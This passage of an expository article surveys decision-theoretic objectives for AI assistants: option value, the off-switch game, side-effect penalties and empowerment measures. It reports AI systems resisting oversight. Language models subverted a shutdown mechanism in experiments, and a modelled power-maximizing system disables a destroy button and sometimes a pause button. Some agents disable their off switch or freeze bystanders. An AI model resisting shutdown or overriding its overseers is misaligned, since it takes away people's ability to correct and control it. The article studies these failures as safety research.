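The calculation assumes that the user will know what they want by the autumn. If there is an even chance of that, and they will otherwise take A, the voucher is worth 0.95 and the limit falls to 0.05. If the user instead picks the wrong course with probability ε, the voucher is worth 1 − ε − c, so the assistant should buy it only if c + ε is below 0.1.

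Acting now can leave the alternatives open. If the user can switch from A to B later for a fee of 0.5, enrolling in A is worth 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, because they will pay the fee only one time in ten. That is better than buying a voucher for 0.08, which is worth 0.92. Waiting can also lose an option. Suppose there is no voucher and no switching, and the assistant can wait for free, but A may fill up in the meantime with probability q. Waiting is then worth 1 − 0.9q and enrolling now is worth 0.9, so the assistant should enrol the user now if q is above about 11%.

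The formula also assumes that extra options do no harm. If a user expects them to cause temptation or regret, the assistant would have to subtract that harm from the value of the menu.

### Paying for courses that are not on the list

Suppose there is also a probability e that the user will want a course that is not on the assistant's list, in which case that course is worth w and the listed ones are worth nothing. The assistant can pay a further d for a voucher that covers any course. The wider voucher adds e × w to the expected value, so it is worth the extra payment if e × w is greater than d. With e = 0.05 and w = 1, d has to be below 0.05.

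The assistant should compare all three actions at once. Suppose e = 0.1, w = 1, c = 0.12 and d = 0.03:

| Action | Value |
|---|---|
| Enrol in A | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Voucher for A or B | 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78 |
| Voucher for any course | 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.85 |

An assistant that first compared enrolment with the ordinary voucher would reject that voucher and might never consider the wider voucher, which is the best of the three options.

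The user's choices among listed courses reveal neither e nor w. The possibility of an unlisted want multiplies the value of every listed menu by 1 − e, which leaves their order unchanged, and w doesn't appear in those values. The amounts the user would pay don't reveal them either, because a user with e = 0.05 would offer 5% less for everything, as would a user whose wants were slightly weaker.

The assistant can learn more from what the user would pay for the wider voucher, or from Piermont's test of how much they would need to be paid to commit to a plan. But both amounts depend on whether the user suspects the list is incomplete. If they don't, the assistant has to rely on its own estimate. It can at least work out how large e must be for the wider voucher to be worthwhile. With d = 0.03 and w = 1, more than three users in a hundred would have to end up wanting something unlisted.

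### Asking before acting

The assistant can also propose an action and let the user decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to maximize the human's utility, but it has incomplete information about what that utility is.

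*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the game with an example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average. If she refuses, she gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

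This is the menu rule with two options, because asking leaves Alice with {hotel, no hotel} and she picks the better one. The gain of 8 over booking at once is also a quasi-option value, like the gain from waiting for news about the valley's plants, except that here the news comes from Alice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human. A confident robot still gains by asking, but less. Suppose the robot thinks the hotel's value to the human is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking is then worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that the human wants the hotel, and its average value in those cases is 45.

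The proof assumes that Alice's answer reflects her interests. If she approved or refused at random, asking would be worth some fraction of 10, and Rob would do better to book without asking. The paper's example is that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

A question also takes up the user's time. If the time Alice spends answering is worth 1 to her, Rob should ask when the gain from asking is 8 but not when it is 0.5. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that if there is a penalty for asking, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational. They conclude that people who want to stay in charge shouldn't penalize the robot for asking. But if a busy user finds questions tiresome, an assistant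 that ignores this will ask more than the user wants.

### Why the result is not guaranteed

Neth gives two reasons why an assistant that is uncertain about its user's preferences might still not ask.

An assistant may not value learning. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome can violate the first assumption, and it may avoid information because some evidence is misleading. The second assumption is also hard to meet, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Neth argues that a sophisticated agent would realize that its own updating might fail, and that any such doubt makes it rational to refuse free information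 in some situations.

The other reason is that the user's answer may be wrong. Alice may misspeak, deceive herself or have a strategic reason to mislead Rob. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth to her. When the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. Rob would still gain nothing by not listening to Alice, but with ε = 0.02 it would book whatever she said. Her refusal would be a mistake about 16% of the time. A hotel she refused by mistake would be worth 45 to her on average, and one she didn't want would be worth −5, so after a refusal the hotel is still worth about 0.16 × 45 − 0.84 × 5 = 3 to her on average.

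Deferring differs from learning because it commits Rob to doing as Alice says.

The 1.2% limit applies to a very confident assistant. In the original example, where the hotel is worth between −40 and 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so asking is better than booking as long as Alice is wrong less than about 31% of the time.

It also matters which answers are wrong. Neth assumes that errors are equally likely at every value of the hotel, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. In their model, the human approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With this formula and the confident Rob, asking remains better than booking until about 8% of answers are wrong. This limit allows more errors, but it applies to slips and close calls. Someone who lies about what they want, or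 deceives themselves, may do so when a lot is at stake.

Neth also answers several objections. To the objection that a 1% error rate is too high, Neth replies that a similar example works for any rate above zero, provided Rob is confident enough. Overruling an unreliable answer is rational only if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. The game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly in advance, but now they have to specify the right beliefs about those preferences. Even if failures to ask are rare, one could be disastrous when the action is irreversible. Neth uses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

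Two other results narrow the guarantee further. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI has new reasons to disable its off switch when it and the human each see only part of the situation. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human sometimes chooses wrongly, asking is never the best choice for a robot that is certain of the human's utility. In 1,000 simulations, robots that learned a user's utility from 30 noisy choices never asked if they kept only a single best estimate, but sometimes asked if they tracked their uncertainty.

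Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person who has to choose between two things they can't compare may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes the person has a complete ranking will treat this as an error. An assistant that makes its user choose between pottery and statistics before the user knows which they want may therefore conclude that the user is unreliable, and then ask them less often. It would do better to accept "I can't say yet" as an answer.

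### Penalties for closing off possibilities

Before assistants could ask useful questions in ordinary language, researchers in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take, were looking for ways to stop AI systems from destroying options by accident. For example, a designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to penalize it for breaking a vase in its path. Three proposals from 2018 to 2020 discourage such side effects by measuring what the agent can still achieve after it acts.

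An older method rewarded the agent for being able to return to its starting point. This fails when the task itself is irreversible. A robot making an omelette has to break some eggs, so it loses the reward even if it does no other damage, and it loses no more if it also sets the kitchen on fire.

**Relative reachability.** Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the agent's current situation with a *baseline*, such as the situation if it had done nothing. The penalty is

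average over all situations s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. It is 1 if the agent is already at s, falls with each step needed, and is 0 if s is out of reach. In one test, a box blocked the agent's way to the goal in a small grid world. Pushing the box into a corner was quicker than pushing it aside, but made more situations unreachable. Agents with the new penalty pushed it aside, while agents penalized only for losing the ability to return to the baseline pushed it into the corner.

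The choice of baseline mattered just as much. When the baseline was the starting situation, the agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating the sushi would have made some situations unreachable. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

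**Attainable utility preservation.** Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable situations with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i if it took action a in situation s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent receives its ordinary reward minus this penalty, after rescaling. It loses reward whether it becomes more or less able to achieve the goals. The penalty counts gains because an agent about to be switched off could keep all its goals within reach by disabling the switch, and a penalty that counted only losses would not discourage that.

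The full version passed all five of the paper's grid-world tests. It left a crate movable, avoided bumping into a person, left its off switch alone, didn't undo a rescue and didn't interfere with a moving pallet. Relative reachability with the "never having acted" baseline failed the off-switch and rescue tests. A simpler version of the new method, which learned without a model of its surroundings, also failed the off-switch test. Five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate test. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used one random goal in much larger simulated worlds, where the agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

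**Future tasks.** Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else later. Apart from scaling factors, the agent's extra reward is

Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(now)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, and Vᵢ(now) is the best the agent could do at that task from its current situation. The formula has the same form as the menu formula, with tasks in place of tastes. The paper treats every possible goal as equally likely, much as counting the options on a menu gives every taste equal weight.

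On its own, this reward also leads the agent to take the sushi. The paper therefore replaces Vᵢ(now) with the smaller of Vᵢ(now) and Vᵢ(baseline) when outcomes are certain, so the agent gains nothing by saving possibilities that would have disappeared without it. The table gives the average number of interferences per run in the sushi test and the average number of side effects per run in the other tests. In the coin tests, the agent can collect coins faster by pushing boxes into irreversible positions.

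| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins, 2 boxes | Coins, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the largest test. The neural network could handle that test, but it was less reliable on more complex tests.

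The sushi problem applies to the assistant's menu rule too. An assistant that counts only its own user's options might reserve a place on every course in the college, or tables at five restaurants, and release them at the last minute. The rule prevents this only if it also counts what other people lose. A "do nothing" baseline would also stop the hoarding, but under it the assistant would get no credit for confirming a place on a course that the user would otherwise lose tonight.

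### Whose options these penalties protect

All three penalties measure what the agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues use this measure because they expect designers to notice mistakes and give the agent a better objective, which it can pursue only if it hasn't already broken the equipment. As long as people can redirect the agent, they can have it do anything it is able to do.

Preserving the agent's options may not preserve the user's when people can't redirect the agent, or want to do something themselves. A household robot that moves everything to a high shelf can still reach it all, but its owner can't. An assistant that keeps the course voucher in an account only it can open loses none of its own options. Transferring the voucher to the user might incur a penalty, because the assistant could no longer redeem it.

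The same conflict arises with the off switch. In the 2018 tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with the "never having acted" baseline disabled the switch when the new penalties counted only losses of ability. They left it alone when the penalties counted any change, but according to the paper, this can also discourage changes people want. In the menu rule, M(a) is the set of options the user will have, so the voucher counts only if the user can use it. Objectives based on empowerment likewise measure what a person's own actions can bring about.

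The penalties also do not remove the need to know what people might want. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that human feedback could teach the agent which situations matter most, and in 2020 that it could supply the probabilities of future tasks. An agent that used these probabilities would need much the same information as an assistant using the menu rule.

### Making the assistant ask

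Later work considers settings more complex than a grid. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that impact penalties are hard to apply to advanced agents because they require the agent to observe the state of its environment, which is often impossible in open-ended settings. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts attainable utility preservation to this problem by comparing what the agent, given its beliefs, expects to be achievable before and after an action.

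Nayebi also avoids relying on uncertainty to make the agent ask. The agent has five separate objectives, in this order of priority:

1. wait for the human's decision
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid closing off possibilities
5. do the task

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for failing to wait. In the hotel example, Rob would ask Alice no matter how confident it was or how often she made mistakes, so Neth's 1.2% limit would no longer apply. Benavoli and colleagues propose a similar priority for shutdown instructions.

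This ensures deference, but it doesn't improve the answers. Nayebi proves that an agent can defer perfectly and still leave people worse off. The further proof that people benefit assumes the human always stops the agent when, given what the human knows, stopping is better on average. If Alice often approves hotels she will hate, Rob's obedience won't help her. Being asked about every action would also exhaust someone whose assistant takes hundreds of small steps a day.

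A developer could set a less strict, fixed rule that the assistant must ask before any action it can't undo. If the assistant is 99% sure that the user wants a €5 non-refundable ticket, asking saves 5 cents on average, which is probably not worth the interruption. If it is 99.9% sure that the user wants to delete a photo archive worth €5,000 to them, asking saves €5 on average. Under the menu rule, the assistant would buy the ticket without asking but ask before deleting the photos, while under the fixed rule it would ask in both cases.

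The fixed rule is safer when the assistant is overconfident. An assistant that was wrongly 99.999% sure about the photos would expect to save only 5 cents by asking, and might delete them. The fixed rule would still make it ask, provided it recognized that the deletion was permanent. But a rule that covers only actions doesn't help when a course fills up while the assistant waits. A combined rule could use the calculation for small losses, require the assistant to ask before risking a large irreversible one, and have it remind the user when waiting would close off an option.

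A language model given such a rule may not follow it. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments in which models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message.

Training an assistant only on examples of what not to do may not teach it to ask for clarification. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares several ways of training tool-using agents on negative examples. In test tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions learned to ask. The paper notes that earlier work training agents on dialogues where they asked for clarification also found that agents need positive examples.

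## AI objectives that increase what people are able to do

Side-effect penalties preserve what an AI system can achieve. An assistant could instead try to increase what its user can achieve, and let the user decide how to use that ability. This requires a measure of ability that doesn't depend on what the user wants, and most work in this area uses *empowerment*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a goal that could suit any animal or robot. The same principle, "everything else being equal, keep your options open," could apply to a bacterium, which can reach more places if it has sugar, and to a person, who has more opportunities with money.

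### Control, measured in bits

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives. Write A for a sequence of actions and S for what the agent's sensors register afterwards:

empowerment = max I(A; S), with the maximum taken over all ways of choosing A

I(A; S) is the *mutual information* between A and S, the average amount one learns about A by observing S. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

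Suppose a user has two buttons, one that books pottery and one that books statistics. If the buttons always work, the booking shows which one the user pressed, so the user's empowerment is 1 bit. If both buttons book pottery, the booking shows nothing and empowerment is 0. If each button books the wrong course one time in ten, the booking leaves some doubt, and empowerment is

1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.53 bits

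A user who can reliably bring about any one of k different results has an empowerment of log₂ k, which is 2 bits for four courses and 3 bits for eight. In such cases, empowerment ranks menus by the number of options, as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms do. Unlike Kreps's formula, it ignores how much the user might want each option. A voucher good for either pottery or a course on a repealed tax law gives the user 1 bit, as does one for pottery or statistics. Klyubin and colleagues accept this. If an animal in a dark cave can produce a flash of light and see it, the flash adds to its empowerment whether or not it is useful.

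Actions with the same effect count as one, but whether two effects are the same depends on what the sensors register. The measure therefore removes duplicate options only when the sensors don't distinguish their effects. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right have the same result if we look only at the page, and different results if we include what the reader feels. Ten start times for one pottery course likewise count as one result or ten, depending on whether the measure includes the time.

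### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) reports the first user study of an assistant based on this idea. The assistant receives its ordinary reward, for things like avoiding collisions, plus a constant times the human's empowerment.

In one simulation, a person in a small grid world heads for a goal but can't move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know the goal. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements. These are the results of 100 trials in which the person started in the centre, surrounded by four blocks:

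| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference worked better when the list of goals was short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant could move a block onto the real goal. The person would then wait beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and both would be stuck. The empowerment assistant didn't use a list of goals, so it couldn't make this mistake, but it took nearly twice as many steps as the best goal-inference assistant.

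In the user study, 20 people played a video game in which they tried to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override their controls but couldn't see the flags. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained using this estimate, and 17% of the time with one trained without it. They said the copilot trained with the estimate made parts of the task easier, though there was no clear difference in how much control they felt they had.

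The copilot helped mainly by keeping the craft steady. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing. Since a hovering craft can still reach many places and a landed one can't, an assistant whose only objective is to keep options open will interfere when the user tries to choose one.

### Estimating empowerment from what people do

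Random continuations work poorly in more complicated settings, and they include many futures that nobody would want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the human's actions and later situations, given how the human actually behaves. The original definition of empowerment takes the maximum over possible ways of acting.

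They estimate it with *contrastive* learning. A neural network sees a situation and a batch of possible futures, and learns to pick out the one that really followed. It learns to do this both with and without knowing the human's latest action. Comparing its two scores gives an estimate of

log [P(future, given the situation and the human's action) / P(future, given the situation)]

The assistant's reward is this quantity. If a user's request makes a place in the pottery class 90% likely, and the average likelihood across all the requests they might have made is 45%, the request has doubled the probability. The assistant's reward is then 1 bit.

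Measuring empowerment from actual behaviour has a drawback when wants may change. Someone who always books pottery has an effective empowerment of zero, however many courses the voucher covers, because their action is known in advance and so carries no information. The assistant could drop the other courses without lowering the score. A user who picks at random from ten courses would have the highest possible score, log₂ 10 or about 3.3 bits.

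Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the human's average reward, where β measures how consistently the human chooses better actions. More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. The proof assumes that the human's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all situations. Without this assumption, an assistant could increase empowerment by opening up many situations that nobody wants. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) relies on the same assumption when relating the empowerment of language models to the rewards they earn.

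In the grid world with two blocks, the new method did about as well as the 2020 one, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Average scores in three kitchens were:

| Assistant's method | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
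|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Inferring the human's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| The 2020 method | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Random moves | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The "human" cook was a program trained to imitate people, so these scores don't show how real people would respond. Myers and colleagues note that the method requires observing the human's actions, which may be hard outside a game.

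### Writing the predictable part and stopping

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Under their method, the model completes only what is predictable and stops at the programmer's next real decision.

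To create training examples, the method cuts a program at a random point. A language model estimates the probability of the text that follows, and the method keeps the longest stretch after the cut whose total probability is above 2^(−η). Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5, each given the text before it. The running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.46. If η is 0.32, the threshold is 0.8, so the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

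Typing predictable text gives a person little empowerment, meaning influence over the program, because anyone could have guessed what they would type. If the assistant types that text, the person's next keystroke makes more difference. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate of this influence a rough approximation. It requires only finished text, with no ratings from users.

They first tested the method with another language model in the programmer's place. On a set of 554 programming problems, the new assistants increased the share it solved by an average of 192% compared with assistants trained on fixed-length continuations. In a double-blind study, 18 people then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, one trained with the new rule and one an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion:

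| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The new assistant's higher acceptance rate applies to fewer suggestions. Multiplying the averages gives about 17 accepted suggestions per participant for the new assistant and 21 for the other, so people seem to have liked the new one partly because it interrupted them less. An untrained assistant that made shorter and rarer suggestions might have narrowed the gap. The study used a threshold of 1/16 rather than 0.8, which allows much less predictable completions. A preference after 15 minutes doesn't show that an assistant leaves people better able to act. *Who's in Charge?*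 (2026), a large-scale study of how people use AI assistants, warns that systems optimized for short-term satisfaction may come to undermine long-term empowerment.

A course-booking assistant that followed the rule would fill in the user's name and address and stop at the choice of course. But if nine in ten users choose course A, it might fill that in too, because it would stop only where a choice is hard to predict, however important the choice is. A programmer can delete a wrong suggestion in a second, but an assistant making a non-refundable booking would also need to consider what a wrong guess would cost.

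### From bits of control to reachable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the original measure has no clear connection to achieving goals. They start with a person's ability to attain each possible goal, where a goal is any set of situations the person might want to bring about. If the goal g already holds in situation s, the ability C(g, s) is 1. Otherwise,

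C(g, s) = γ × the average of C(g, next situation)

unless the process has ended without reaching the goal, in which case C is 0. Here γ is slightly below 1, so C is the probability that the person attains the goal, reduced a little for each step of delay. The calculation uses a model of how people with that goal would behave, including their mistakes. The AI system never estimates which goal the person actually has.

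The person's power is then

power = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

where ζ is a number greater than 1. Someone who can certainly attain any one of k goals, and no others, has log₂ k bits of power, the same as their empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms. Under the first three, power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are; power rises as any goal becomes more attainable; and goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect the comparison between them. Under the fourth, adding an unattainable goal doesn't change power. These four axioms imply that power is an increasing function of a sum with one term, f(C), for each goal.

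Under the fifth axiom, *reliability preference*, moving ability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so f must curve upwards. Under the sixth, delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations gives more power. Of the remaining functions, only multiples of C^ζ with ζ above 1 satisfy this. Under the seventh, power adds up across unrelated parts of life. Someone who can choose any of four courses and, separately, any of eight holidays can bring about 32 combinations. Their power should be 2 + 3 = 5 bits, which requires a logarithm to turn the product into a sum.

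The first axiom plays the same role as the no-choice axiom in rankings by freedom, and is open to the same objections. Reliability preference is new. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the work, illustrates it with a choice between two certain outcomes and a choice between two coin tosses. For example, one voucher might let the user choose a guaranteed place in either pottery or statistics, while another lets the user choose between a coin toss for pottery or statistics and a coin toss for Portuguese or drawing. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 for the first voucher (1 bit) and 4 × (1/2)² = 1 for the second (0 bits).

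A user who is equally likely to want any of the four courses has a 50% chance of getting the right one with either voucher. The vouchers are therefore equally good under expected utility, and the preference for the first comes from ζ, not from uncertainty about tastes. Certainty has benefits, such as being able to plan, but the axiom can disadvantage people with unusual wants. Suppose a user has a 0.6 chance of getting into Portuguese if they want it, and a 0.4 chance of getting into pottery if they want that. Changing these chances to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the sum of their squares from 0.52 to 0.82. The assistant would count this as an improvement, although a user who turned out to want pottery would be much worse off.

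### How many options to offer and how often to ask

A system that maximized the original measure would offer as many distinct options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's system would stop earlier, because people make more mistakes with longer menus. In their example, a person who wants one of k options picks it with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Power is therefore

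log₂ k + ζ × log₂ [e^β/(e^β + k − 1)]

The first term rises with k and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^β + k − 1 = ζk, so the best length is

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

For β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6.4, and six is the best whole number:

| Options | Chance of picking the wanted one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 12 | 40% | 0.95 |
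| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

The best number of options to offer depends heavily on both β and ζ. If β is 1, the best menu has about two options, and if β is 4, it has about 54. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, mainly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Complete control over k goals then scores log₂ k, while leaving everything to an even lottery between them scores −log₂ k. This is a mathematical convenience, but it affects the menu, since a designer who chose ζ = 1.5 would offer twice as many options as one who chose ζ = 2.

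Mistakes limit the size of the menu only when the designer also values reliability. Without that preference (ζ = 1), the sum is k × e^β/(e^β + k − 1), which keeps rising as the menu grows. If the user could want anything in a large catalogue, each extra course makes the menu more likely to include the right one, and this outweighs the extra mistakes. A menu of six is not a general recommendation, since experiments disagree about when long lists put people off and the example doesn't allow for a shortlist.

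The same measure can lead the system to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants A or B, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and loses 1% of the value of the goal with each exchange. If the system obeys the first command, the person's ability to attain the goal is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. If it asks them to confirm once, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, the ability rises to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, because it takes time and gives the person another chance to make a mistake. The system therefore asks for confirmation once. If people gave the wrong answer only 1% of the time, it would obey the first command.

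This system forms no beliefs about what the human wants, so it cannot become confident about that and stop asking, as the robot in the off-switch game may. It still needs a correct estimate of how often people make mistakes. It would also tend to make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better when they know what a command will do.

### Accepting a pause, preventing destruction

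Heitzig and Potham also ask whether such a system would let people switch it off. In their example, the system can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. An enabled button gives the person an extra bit of power, because they can choose whether to press it. If they pause the system, they lose whatever power its help was giving them until they restart it, and if they destroy it, they lose that power permanently.

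For most settings, the system leaves the pause button enabled and disables the destroy button. When people already have a lot of power, it allows pausing roughly as long as

the chance of being paused at each step × the bits of power its help adds < 1

In a simulation, the limit is about a 1 in 11 chance when the system's help is worth 10 bits. By the rough formula, help worth 50 bits would lower the limit to about 1 in 50, so a more useful system is less willing to be paused. The system is much stricter about the destroy button. With help worth 10 bits, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 for the system and a 5% chance of a pause, the approximation implies that it would enable the destroy button only if the chance of someone pressing it were below about 0.1% at each step.

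Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether this is a flaw, since the system refuses only when refusing increases people's power as the formula measures it. But people most need the pause button when that measurement is wrong, and a system that overestimated how much it was helping would disable the button because of that error. Nayebi's priorities avoid this by ranking the off switch above the task. Heitzig and Potham suggest other safeguards, including maximizing power only approximately, because the formula will miss some aspects of it, and having the system assume a small risk that it will become corrupted and start reducing people's power.

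### People the assistant does not serve

An assistant that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so colleagues can't find one. They say an assistant *disempowers* a bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment is lower than it would be with a reference assistant. In their experiments, the reference assistant moved at random.

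They tested this in 400 randomly generated grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the way. The assistant either maximized the user's empowerment or inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts in each row:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
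|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant stopped on the bystander's goal or blocked a gap the bystander needed to pass through. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed them because doing so wouldn't have helped the user. These percentages count layouts and don't measure how much each bystander lost. The comparison with a random assistant also matters, because random moves will sometimes free a trapped bystander by luck.

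The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference. The empowerment assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop them. That protection is a side effect of the calculation, and a different estimate of empowerment might remove it.

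As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 new layouts where the original assistant disempowered the bystander, the change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer. It is not obvious how much weight each person should get, and the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do.

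A simple sum also lets a large gain for one person make up for any loss to another. Heitzig and Potham's formula for several people limits this:

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person)

Suppose ξ = 1, the user has 3 bits and a bystander has 1. An assistant could raise the user to 10 bits by taking away the bystander's only bit. The simple sum would rise from 4 to 10, but the total under this formula would fall from 0.68 to just below 0. No gain for the user could make up for the bystander's loss. The formula would therefore stop an assistant from reserving every table in town for one diner if that left someone else with nowhere to eat. It would also make the assistant less useful to the person who pays for it, as in the experiment.

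### Unknown wants and known ones

Being neutral between goals protects wants that nobody has expressed. An assistant that knows about the book-restoration course counts it fully even if the user has never heard of it, which Kreps's method can't do. But neutrality protects only goals that the assistant's model of the world can represent, and the protection depends on how finely the model divides them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals with many variants can distort their measure. They suggest making every situation in the model a goal, but someone still has to decide how detailed the model should be.

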